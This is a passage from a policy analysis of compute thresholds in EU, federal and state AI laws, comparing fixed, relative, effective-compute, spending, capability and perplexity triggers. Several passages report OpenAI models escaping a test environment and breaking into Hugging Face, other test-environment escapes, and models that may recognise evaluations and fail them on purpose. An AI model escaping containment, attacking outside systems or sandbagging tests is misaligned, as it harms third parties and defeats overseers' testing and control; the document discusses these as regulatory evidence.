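Choosing that number is harder than the debate of 2025 suggested. On Epoch AI's list from the middle of that year, only two models had an estimate above 10^26 FLOP, and one of those estimates was speculative. A threshold there would have caught far fewer than the 10 to 20 models that Erben and colleagues wanted unless training runs kept growing quickly, and they did not grow quickly enough. If the Commission had adopted 10^26, the presumption would not have covered most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some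 that advanced the frontier. A threshold of 3 × 10^25 would have caught 12 of the 25 models with numerical estimates in 2025. It might be too high or too low today, but outsiders can't easily tell because so few developers publish their compute. The Commission is better placed to judge, since developers have to notify it.

Erben and colleagues named two developments that could defeat this kind of adjustment. Better algorithms could outpace the growth of training runs, or developers could keep the same base model and improve it with post-training that takes little compute. They wrote that the second would make compute thresholds useless for prevention, but they saw no sign of it in 2025. R1 and GPT-5 are at least partial examples of it, although reinforcement learning has since become a large part of some developers' training compute. The threshold leaves out models of this kind that it should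 cover, and raising it would leave out more.

The procedure for changing the number is fast enough. Parliament or the governments can take up to six months to consider a delegated act. At Epoch AI's rate, frontier training compute would grow by a factor of about 2.2 in that time, which the Commission could allow for in advance. American presidents used a comparable power to raise the export limit on computers seven times in eight years. The delay in Europe comes from the Commission's freedom to decide when a change is necessary. It did little harm in this case, because acting on the advice of 2025 would have produced a worse threshold for 2026, but a regulator cannot count on that happening again.

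A delegated act can also add benchmarks and other indicators of capability, which would help with efficient models that a compute count misses. It probably cannot replace training compute with a different quantity, such as one that includes inference, because Article 51 lets the Commission only amend or supplement the existing thresholds. Replacing the measure would take new legislation, as it did in the United States after Congress had written the old unit of computer speed into law. Until then, the Commission has to use designation to cover capable models below 10^25. Its internal note of February 2026 listed the criteria for systemic risk among the items to set aside, so the Commission was prioritizing a review of the 10^25 figure over the part of the law that could cover such models.

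## The American line at 10^26 operations

The main American threshold is ten times the European one, and most of the pressure is to lower it. It dates from an executive order of October 2023 and remains in SB 53, California's law on frontier models, which took effect on January 1, 2026. Before the end of that year, Anthropic had disclosed that most of its 2026 models fell below 10^26 FLOP, and California legislators had introduced a bill to lower the threshold to 10^25. Export limits on computers, by contrast, had only ever risen.

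### An interim figure in an executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It required companies to tell the Commerce Department about any training run above 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including planned runs, and about their security measures and safety tests. Because the order counted integer (whole-number) operations as well as floating-point ones, a developer could not reduce its total by switching number formats.

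The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, which need little compute. The order also covered computing clusters able to perform 10^20 operations a second. Such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days at full speed, or in a little over three weeks at a more realistic half speed.

These numbers were to apply only until Commerce set its own technical conditions, which it was supposed to update regularly. Commerce had not finalised any when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

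The order was in force for almost 15 months, and no model released in that time is known to have exceeded 10^26 operations. The first known model to do so was xAI's Grok-3, released a month after the revocation. Setting the threshold above every existing model has the advantage that the government gets notice of the next generation without covering older models. But it also meant that when California adopted the same number, nobody had been able to check whether models above 10^26 were more dangerous than those below it.

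### SB 1047 and its cost test

California's first attempt was SB 1047, a 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing at market prices. Developers would have needed a way to shut these models down and a yearly audit by outsiders.

Both houses passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In his veto message, quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, he objected that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security". He worried that the threshold would leave out models the law should cover.

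The cost test would have made that problem worse over time. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. If rental prices have tracked Epoch AI's estimate that chip performance per dollar rises 49% a year, the same money would buy nearly 4 × 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2026. A model would have to pass both tests, so the effective threshold would have risen almost threefold without anyone deciding to raise it, even though better methods are a reason to lower it.

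The bill did include a way to correct this. According to the California Legislature's summary, the state's Government Operations Agency would have had to update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year from 2027, subject to a board's approval. The agency would also have set a separate compute threshold for fine-tuned versions of covered models, according to the text of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* in ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws. If the agency had not acted by 2027, the original definition would have stayed in force.

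### What SB 53 counts

Newsom signed Wiener's second bill, SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act), on September 29, 2025, according to the United States Studies Centre. The act defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one trained on broad data for many uses) trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer, according to the National Law Review.

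The count includes the first training stage and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations for the first stage and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total is 9 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. The developer later applies another 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning to the same model and releases it under a new name. The total is now 1.1 × 10^26, so the new version is a frontier model. Unlike the European guidelines, the definition does not mention compute used to generate synthetic training data.

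Most of the law's duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. These companies must publish a safety framework and regularly assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, such as publishing a report on each new frontier model when they release it and telling the state about critical safety incidents.

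The revenue test was a late addition to the bill. A California Assembly committee analysis of July 2025 describes an amendment that set it at $100 million "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups", and the final version raised the figure to $500 million. Legislators accepted that this left a gap. One of the law's findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), is that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may then require new legislation.

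SB 53 is much harder to update than SB 1047 would have been. An earlier draft let the state adjust the law's scope by regulation, but legislators replaced this power with a yearly report, according to a later California Assembly analysis. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions, according to a California Legislature analysis. The department takes public comments on the terms "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" through an online form. It can only recommend a new compute threshold, and the Legislature has to pass a bill to adopt it.

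Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, considers this tolerable for a state but not for the federal government. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that state legislatures such as California's pass hundreds of bills a year, whereas Congress can take years to update a law even when most members agree. The export limits support this view, because Congress had written their outdated unit into a statute.

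When SB 53 was new, experts disagreed about whether it covered any models. Brookings wrote that no existing model met the threshold and that current training runs were several orders of magnitude below it. The Carnegie Endowment reported that a few models exceeded it. Epoch AI's estimates for Grok-3 and Grok-4 are both more than four times the threshold, so Carnegie was right if those estimates are even roughly correct. Experts could make such a large mistake about a public law only because developers keep their training compute secret.

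### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, several months before Newsom signed SB 53. It also used 10^26 operations, combined with a $100 million cost test like SB 1047's. But to try to deal with distillation, it covered some models derived from frontier models as well, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*.

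A distilled model counted only if the computing for it cost more than $5 million, which buys about 7 × 10^24 FLOP at Heim and Koessler's prices. Distilling DeepSeek-R1 into a model with 32 billion parameters takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, which costs less than $600 at the same prices. The provision would therefore have covered a large distilled model trained almost from scratch, but not the cheap distilled models that spread a capability fastest.

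New York's governor can ask for changes to a bill before signing it, and MultiState (2025) predicted that Governor Kathy Hochul might use this power to bring the two laws closer together. She did so when she signed the act in December 2025. Illinois followed with a third law in 2026. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute comparison of the three laws, describes them all as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, says California's law inspired the other two.

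Similar state laws may diverge over time. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that American states still disagree on key definitions and on scope. If California lowers its threshold and New York does not, the same model could be a frontier model in California and unregulated in New York. Large developers would probably follow the stricter rule everywhere, but a company that sells in New York and not in California could ignore it.

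### Leading models below 10^26

The clearest evidence that the threshold misses leading models is Sam McCandlish's disclosure, on December 4, 2026, that most of that year's Claude models fell below it. McCandlish oversees safety as Anthropic scales up its models. According to IT之家, he also said that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute. He acknowledged that revealing even this much put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage, but thought the public debate now mattered more.

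He gave no totals for individual models, so outsiders cannot tell which Claude models SB 53 covers or how far below the threshold the others are. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly Opus 5.0, are below the threshold. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, five weeks before the law took effect. If Nesov is right, a leading model was already below the threshold at that time.

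Anthropic has an interest in the rules, but McCandlish's disclosure of its figures does not obviously serve that interest. He used the figures to argue for a lower threshold, which he expects to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes its training is unusually efficient. He said he could not check this because Anthropic does not know its rivals' figures. The disclosure is good evidence that the 10^26 threshold misses some leading models, but it does not establish how many OpenAI or Google models also fall below it.

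When Anthropic supported SB 53 in 2025, it described 10^26 as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for models from large developers. McCandlish thinks regulators should look beyond the size of a single training run to what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research. McCandlish expects progress to accelerate as AI does more to improve algorithms, even if training runs grow little. In that case, any fixed threshold would become outdated sooner.

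### The Hugging Face incident

McCandlish argued that relying on 10^26 operations alone had left one incident outside the law. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been measuring the models' hacking ability and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking other systems. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model.

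State officials gave a different reason. At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. He was referring to the seriousness of an incident, not training compute. KQED explains that SB 53 requires a report only if an incident kills or injures someone or causes catastrophic harm, and that it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The Assembly's later analysis shows that legislators had narrowed several categories of incident to those that cause actual harm.

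To be reportable, an incident has to involve a frontier model and meet these criteria. OpenAI's models may have been below 10^26 operations, as McCandlish implied, but outsiders can't check. Even with a threshold of 10^25, OpenAI would not have had to report the attack, because it didn't meet the incident criteria. The lower threshold could have helped before the attack, by requiring OpenAI to assess the risks of using the unreleased model internally if its training compute was between 10^25 and 10^26.

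Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident because the bill could be triggered in several ways. This is plausible for the incident criteria, but the models would also have had to meet the compute and cost thresholds, or count as modified versions of a model that did. By 2026, meeting the cost threshold alone might have taken several times 10^26 FLOP.

In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to propose stronger rules, and the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on November 18. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report followed dozens of incidents in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. It recommends broader incident reporting, independent testing at every stage of development, and state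 powers to shut down dangerous models in an emergency and to cap the use of AI to build its own successors. None of the main recommendations listed by the governor's office changes the compute threshold. They respond more directly than a lower threshold would to the reason the state gave for not requiring a report on the Hugging Face attack.

### AB 1 and David Sacks's objection

Less than three weeks later, on December 7, Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, also called the ASSURE Act, which would rewrite SB 53. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the bill would lower the threshold to 10^25, strengthen enforcement and place outside evaluators inside AI companies. The speaker of the Assembly is a co-author, and the state attorney general is a co-sponsor. Mowshowitz says the bill carries out the November report's recommendations and in some places goes further.

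David Sacks, who has advised the Trump administration on AI, had already attacked the same number in a federal proposal. In October he wrote that a draft bill from Anthropic, which treated models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models, would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On November 30 he added that leading models use about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the bill's threshold. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that small firms and independent developers would bear costs that richer laboratories could easily absorb.

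Sacks's figure for leading models is too high for many of them. McCandlish's disclosure four days later showed that some frontier models had used less than 10^26 operations. Even Grok 4 used only about half of 10^27, though larger runs may have stayed secret. A threshold near 10^27 would miss most of Anthropic's 2026 models. Sacks's comparison with the very largest runs leaves these models out.

His argument about start-ups is stronger. If rental prices keep following the trend in chip performance, the computing for a 10^25 run will cost about half a million dollars by the end of 2030, which many start-ups could afford. Kumar and Manning's forecast for 10^25 also supports his argument, although it counts models from large companies too. French and German officials made much the same complaint about the European threshold, which has no revenue test.

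SB 53's revenue test removes most of the burden that Sacks describes. The table shows how the current law would treat five hypothetical developers, and how that would change if the state lowered the compute threshold to 10^25 operations but kept the $500 million revenue test.

| Developer's revenue | Training compute | Duties at 10^26 | Duties at 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 2 × 10^25 | None | Lighter |
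| $50 million | 2 × 10^26 | Lighter | Lighter |
| $5 billion, AI company | 5 × 10^25 | None | Full |
| $5 billion, AI company | 2 × 10^26 | Full | Full |
| $5 billion, retailer | 2 × 10^25 | None | Full |

Each developer is assumed to have trained only the model shown. The start-up in the first row would have to publish a report with each new model and notify the state of critical incidents, but would not need the full safety framework. The largest change is for the AI company in the third row. Its position resembles Anthropic's in 2026, except that Anthropic probably has other models above 10^26. Anthropic may therefore already be a large frontier developer whose smaller models are not subject to the duties.

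The retailer in the last row would face the full duties for a model well behind the frontier, because the test counts all of a company's revenue, not just revenue from AI. This supports Sacks's complaint that a low compute threshold covers less capable models. It gives little support to his argument about start-ups, since a company with $5 billion in revenue can afford to comply.

Start-ups that fine-tune someone else's model may have more reason to worry. SB 53 counts compute from the original training run together with compute from later modifications, but it is unclear whether this applies when different companies do the two. If the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP used to train Llama 3.1 405B count toward the total of anyone who modifies it, a start-up could become a frontier developer under a 10^25 threshold by spending a few hundred dollars on fine-tuning. The question affects far fewer models at 10^26.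 California could avoid the problem by adopting something like the European Commission's one-third rule for modified models.

The revenue test also lets a well-funded laboratory with no product on sale train a very capable model without taking on the full duties. Because the test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, a company whose revenue rises from $100 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 becomes a large frontier developer only at the start of 2028. The $500 million test therefore answers most of Sacks's objection by exempting from the full duties some developers whose models could be as dangerous as those of the largest companies.

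AB 1 differs from SB 53 in substance. Mowshowitz says that the bill's meaningful restrictions fall only on frontier laboratories, which would also answer Sacks if the final text keeps them that narrow. However, the governor's office says its proposed baseline standards would apply to all AI developers. Outside evaluators would cost much more than a published report, so the Legislature would have to be more careful about which small companies it covers.

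### How long the line lasted

The answer depends on whether one counts from the executive order or from the law now in force, and on which event one takes as the end. The earliest end date is February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. By Anthropic's account, the model was below 10^26 FLOP, yet it was one of the leading models of its time, particularly for writing software. Grok-3, the first known model above the threshold, was released the same month.

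| Event | Time since the executive order | Time since SB 53 took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet released, February 2025 | 16 months | 10 months before |
| Anthropic begins to recommend 10^25, June 2026 | 31 months | 5 months |
| McCandlish's disclosure, December 2026 | 37 months | 11 months |
| AB 1 takes effect, if passed on the usual schedule, January 2028 | 50 months | 24 months |

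Every proxy has exceptions, so one model such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not have discredited the threshold. But by December 2026 the exceptions included most of a leading company's models for the year. On that evidence, 10^26 served as a way to identify frontier models for at most about three years, and for less than one year as part of SB 53. For much of that time it was untested, because no model had reached it.

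The Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026) confirms that the law took effect on January 1, 2026. The last row is a projection. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, explains that new California laws usually take effect the following January unless two thirds of the Legislature agree to treat them as urgent. A bill introduced in December 2026 and passed during 2027 would therefore apply from January 2028. Legislators introduced AB 1 before the Department of Technology's first review was due, but the ordinary timetable would still leave 10^26 in force for more than a year after Anthropic showed that it was too high.

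By then, a threshold of 10^25 may already miss some models as capable as those it could cover today. McCandlish gave no totals, but suppose that a leading model of 2026 took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If the compute needed for the same capability halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimate, it will fall to 10^25 in about 19 months, or by the middle of 2028. At the tenfold annual rate that Anson Ho has since guessed, the same fall would take a little over eight months, and another developer could match the model while staying below the new threshold before AB 1 took effect.

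AB 1 could still identify the leading developers well after 2028, since they will probably keep training new models with more compute. But lowering the number again would require another bill, unless the Legislature gave an agency the power it took out of SB 53.

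## Keeping, adjusting or replacing a fixed line

AB 1 would replace one fixed number in California's law with another, and the new number would become outdated in the same way. Legislatures can instead keep a fixed threshold but rely on it less, let the threshold change according to a rule, or tie the duties to something other than training compute.

### Compute as a first filter

The case for keeping a compute threshold is strongest when crossing it has few direct consequences. In Heim and Koessler's design, the regulator learns about a model that crosses the threshold, and the developer must devote enough resources to assessing its risks. Tests and risk assessments then determine what else the developer must do. A law can require some precautions at the threshold, but developers should be able to drop them if they prove unnecessary. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, which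 Heim wrote with Matteo Pistillo and two others, also calls for "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", with a way of updating the threshold.

A filter of this kind can help a regulator find most of the dangerous models above the threshold, even if most of the models it catches are harmless. Suppose 100 models exceed the threshold and ten of them are dangerous. A first round of tests correctly flags nine of the ten and wrongly flags nine of the 90 harmless ones. The regulator then examines those 18 models closely, and the developers of the other 82 have paid only for a notification and some tests.

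Heim and Koessler accept that test results and direct estimates of risk are better indicators of danger than compute is, but they argue that a first filter has to work early and cheaply, before there is a model to test or any users to count.

### Hooker's objections

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab at the AI company Cohere, made the opposing case in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing fast, that people overestimate how well they can predict which abilities will appear at which scale, and that the thresholds governments have adopted will probably fail to reduce risk.

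Much of the evidence consists of small models that beat larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, from 2024, outperformed Falcon 180B, which was released a year earlier and has more than 20 times as many parameters. Meta trained Llama on about 15 trillion tokens, and Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. By the usual formula, Llama took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train, about a fifth of Falcon's 3.8 × 10^24.

Hooker also objects that a compute count covers a single model, although a product may combine several models with search and other tools. When Hooker wrote, no model in use met the threshold in the American executive order. Hooker infers that governments were regulating based on a belief about future models instead of checking the harms of existing ones.

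Hooker's essay recommends a risk index that combines compute with other measures, and thresholds that move, for example by selecting a fixed percentile of each year's models. Heim and Koessler agree that Hooker raises relevant problems, but reply that the essay overlooks the limited role a threshold can play and misdescribes the laws that already use one.

### What the filter argument leaves open

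If the threshold is only a filter, Falcon is not a problem, since a regulator can test an unimpressive model and release it from further duties. Llama 3 8B is a harder case, because testing cannot correct the filter's mistakes about models it never selects. If three more dangerous models lie below the threshold in the example above, testing the models above it will not find them. The remaining disagreement is therefore about how many dangerous models need little compute and how quickly their number grows.

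Events have supported Hooker's prediction for the 10^26 threshold, which missed most of Anthropic's models within two and a half years of the essay. At lower thresholds, the evidence is more favorable to Heim and Koessler's view. Even DeepSeek-R1, the usual example of an efficient model, took an estimated 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so a threshold of 10^24 would have covered it, along with many unremarkable models.

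Heim and Koessler's advice on which compute to count has held up less well than their general argument. They wanted regulators to count only the first training stage, because the published scaling laws covered nothing else and because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total. They acknowledged that post-training could improve a model as much as a five- to 20-fold increase in training compute. About a year later, xAI reportedly used as much compute for Grok 4's reinforcement learning as for its first stage, so Heim and Koessler's method would have counted only half the total.

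Hooker, like Heim and Koessler, expects the compute threshold to change over time. Hooker would combine compute with other measures now. Heim and Koessler would do so as scaling laws weaken, and suggest pairing compute with test results to identify the most capable models and with user numbers to identify the most widely used. A draft Chinese AI law that scholars published in 2024 already listed compute, parameters and scale of use together.

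The filter defence does not apply to a threshold that works as a ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China cap training compute, measured in FLOP, with inspectors verifying compliance by tracking AI chips. Later tests could not clear a harmless model above the cap, because nobody would be allowed to train it. The proposal would also prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence, partly to protect the cap, which restricts capability as intended only while training methods stay roughly the same.

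### Scheduled revision

The simplest repair is to make an agency reset the number at regular intervals. If the right number changes g-fold a year, and T years pass between the data behind one revision and the day the next one takes effect, the threshold can end up wrong by a factor of

g^T

With four-fold growth a year, a threshold that is reviewed yearly and then spends six months in parliamentary scrutiny can be wrong by a factor of eight before it is updated. Erben and colleagues recommended to the European Commission a review every six months, which would reduce the error to a factor of four if scrutiny still took six months. The agency could reduce it further, to a factor of two in either direction, by choosing the figure that will be right halfway through those twelve months.

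Revising the threshold can handle any change of rate, provided the agency knows whether to raise or lower it. Heim and Koessler, like Erben and colleagues, give reasons for both. Their reasons for raising it also include evidence that the covered models are fairly safe and the cost to smaller companies that it now covers. An agency free to choose among these reasons can defend almost any figure. The GAO made a similar complaint when presidents justified higher export limits mainly by which computers were available on the market. A statute can prevent this by stating whether the threshold should follow the leading developers or a level of danger, and by setting a default figure in case the agency misses its deadline.

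The agency also needs information about models on both sides of the threshold. Notifications cover only models above it, so an agency that relies on them may notice that the threshold covers too many models but not that it misses some. It would also have to test a sample of models below the threshold. Even then, revising the threshold does not solve the problem of inference compute.

### A line relative to the largest runs

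A relative threshold moves automatically. The law could cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far, or, as Hooker suggests, the top few per cent of each year's models. This would keep it from covering too many models as budgets grow and chips get cheaper. Kumar and Manning forecast about 15 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest, so the regulator's workload would probably stay manageable.

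The rule requires every large developer to report its compute, since an unreported run could leave the threshold too low. One exceptional run can also raise the threshold abruptly, as Grok-3 would have done. Averaging the five largest runs from different companies would soften such jumps. A percentile is less sensitive to one huge model but depends on which small models the regulator includes. If the regulator adds 100 small models to a list of 200, the top 5% grows from 10 models to 15, although nothing has changed at the frontier.

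A relative threshold does not adjust for better methods, so a once-rare capability can spread without being covered. An effective-compute threshold adjusts each model's training compute for better methods and compares the result with a fixed figure. The table assumes that the largest run starts at 10^26 FLOP and grows fourfold a year, and that methods improve threefold a year. The last column shows how many operations a developer would actually have to use to reach the effective-compute threshold.

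| Year | Largest run | Fixed threshold | A tenth of the largest run | Effective compute of 10^25, in actual FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| 1 | 4.0 × 10^26 | 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 6.4 × 10^27 | 10^25 | 6.4 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^23 |

All three thresholds start at the same figure, but after three years the relative threshold is about 1,700 times as high as the effective-compute threshold. The relative threshold would exempt a model trained in year 3 with 10^26 FLOP, even though that model would have the same raw compute as the leading model of year 0 and 27 times its effective compute. The effective-compute threshold would cover the model, but it would also cover training runs that universities and small start-ups could afford, at about $260,000 in Heim and Koessler's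 2024 prices.

A relative threshold therefore suits a law aimed at the leading developers, and an effective-compute threshold suits one aimed at a fixed level of danger. A legislature with both aims could use both thresholds and attach heavier duties to the relative one.

### Measuring effective compute

The difficulty with effective compute is the multiplier, which Epoch AI estimates from the trend in an index of model capability, data on training compute, and a statistical analysis that divides progress between additional compute and better software. On Epoch AI's scale, the best models improve by about 0.6 units a year.

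Suppose the yearly gain is 0.6 units, each tenfold increase in compute is worth 0.5 units, and the leaders' compute grows four-fold a year. Compute then accounts for 0.3 units of the gain and better software for the other 0.3, equivalent to another four-fold increase in compute. If a tenfold increase is worth only 0.4 units, compute accounts for 0.24 and software for 0.36, equivalent to about an eight-fold increase. A modest error in the value of compute can therefore double the estimate of software progress when that progress is expressed as equivalent compute.

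Such errors accumulate. With the 2.1-fold annual improvement that Gundlach and colleagues found, the last row of the table would be about 10^24 FLOP. With the tenfold improvement that Anson Ho guessed, it would be 10^22. If a regulator had to choose a figure from this range, developers would have good reason to challenge it, and a court would have trouble deciding who was right.

Writing a rate into the statute would avoid annual disputes, but rates change. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models were emerging. A multiplier fixed before then could have become too small within months. A single multiplier would also treat all developers as equally efficient, although Mertens and colleagues found 41-fold differences between models. The regulator could instead ask each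 developer to measure its own efficiency by training small models with old and new methods and comparing the compute they need to reach the same loss. That would be fairer to inefficient companies, but the regulator would have to check experiments that companies now keep secret, and gains measured on small models may not hold for large ones.

### Revenue and research spending

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue for regulating the companies that develop the most powerful models. Regulation would be triggered by something such as a company's annual spending on AI research and development. The duties would apply to the company's activities as a whole, including security and the internal use of unreleased models, regardless of which model crosses a compute threshold.

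The advantage of a spending test became clear in 2025, when OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, while its yearly spending on research compute, already in the billions, kept growing. A threshold of $1 billion a year would have covered the company throughout, however it divided its compute between pretraining, reinforcement learning and experiments. The test would need little new data, since large companies already keep accounts, but the law would have to define AI research and add up the spending of affiliated companies.

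Research spending is a better measure for this purpose than total revenue, which SB 53 uses. A $1 billion threshold for research spending would exclude a retailer with $5 billion in revenue and a small AI team, but include a laboratory that has raised several billion dollars and sells nothing.

A spending test identifies the leading developers well, but it misses small developers that cheaply reproduce the abilities of the leaders' models. DeepSeek's distilled models cost very little to make, and anyone who downloads a capable model spends nothing on research. This gap widens every year as methods improve. A law meant to contain a particular ability therefore cannot rely on company size alone.

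### Triggers based on capability

A law could also name the ability that worries legislators and test for it. For example, heavier duties might apply to any model that can turn security fixes into working attacks on a set share of software. In principle, this avoids all the ways a compute threshold becomes outdated, because the test applies whether the ability came from more compute, better data or longer answers.

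The legislature would have to specify the test conditions. In the earlier made-up set of 100 problems, the same model solved 17.5 on average with one attempt per problem and 79.7 with 100 attempts. If the duties began at 50 solved problems, whether the law applied to that model would depend only on how many attempts the test allowed. A regulator worried about well-funded attackers would have to test with as much inference compute as the attackers could afford, and repeat the test as that amount grew.

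Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. The forum post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who expects models to become more aware of evaluations and current methods of checking their alignment to become less reliable. A model that fails tests on purpose would undermine a capability trigger more than a compute trigger.

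The other weakness is timing, since a company can use a model internally before releasing it. Anthropic's figures include three internal models, from August, September and November 2026, that it had not released by early December, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model, but a law that required tests only at release would not yet have applied to it. Testing would have to begin during training, and a regulator needs some earlier signal to know which training runs to ask about. Compute can provide that signal, as Heim and Koessler propose, and so can a company's research spending.

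### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recounts that in 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and two colleagues proposed oversight of superintelligence above a "capability (or resources like compute) threshold". In November 2026 the company's leaders suggested a different measure. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that a model's skill at prediction is a good measure of progress, because most AI methods draw on abilities that the model gains from learning to predict a huge collection of text.

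Perplexity expresses that skill as one number. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities a model gives to the tokens that actually come next in a text of n tokens, then

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n and perplexity = e^L

L is the loss, which OpenAI calls log-perplexity. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI published log-perplexity scores for 13 models, measured on text from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. GPT-4o scored about 0.90. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

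Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only once they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made this part of a broader plan to limit how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the two would loosen the limits as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. They called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". They did not say where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement.

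They argued that common rules would keep cautious developers from falling behind. OpenAI had paused in September the training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a test environment, and it said the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

For a regulator, perplexity has one clear advantage over compute: it reflects improvements in methods without anyone having to estimate a multiplier. Loss depends on effective compute, so methods that produce a better predictor from the same number of operations also lower perplexity. A researcher who posts as Tenobrus made a similar point in remarks collected by Mowshowitz. The researcher, who works at METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced models, said that much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently, which a compute count misses.

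Comparing models from different companies is harder, because the companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a text of 1,000 words equally well, with a total loss of 1,040. If one developer divides the text into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, the losses per token are 0.80 and 0.61. A limit at 0.70 would stop only the second model. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to a limit than they are. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would solve this particular problem.

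The choice of test text is harder to settle. Rivals cannot run OpenAI's test on their own models without seeing its private code, which they could then train on. An independent tester would have to test models on new text that it keeps secret. Even with a perfect test, lower perplexity does not necessarily mean a better model. Veličković (2026), of Google DeepMind, presents evidence against blindly trusting perplexity when choosing between models.

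### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan replied on December 4 with Anthropic's loss figures and three objections. He agreed that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after its first training stage. He also supported the aim of pacing development.

His first objection is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on Anthropic's capability index. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models became far more capable.

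The second objection is that companies could easily evade the limit. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), Kaplan thinks a developer could change its training so that the loss gets worse while the model stays just as capable. It could conceivably do this by holding back text similar to the test material until after the measurement. Compute thresholds are harder to evade in this way because cutting compute normally weakens the model.

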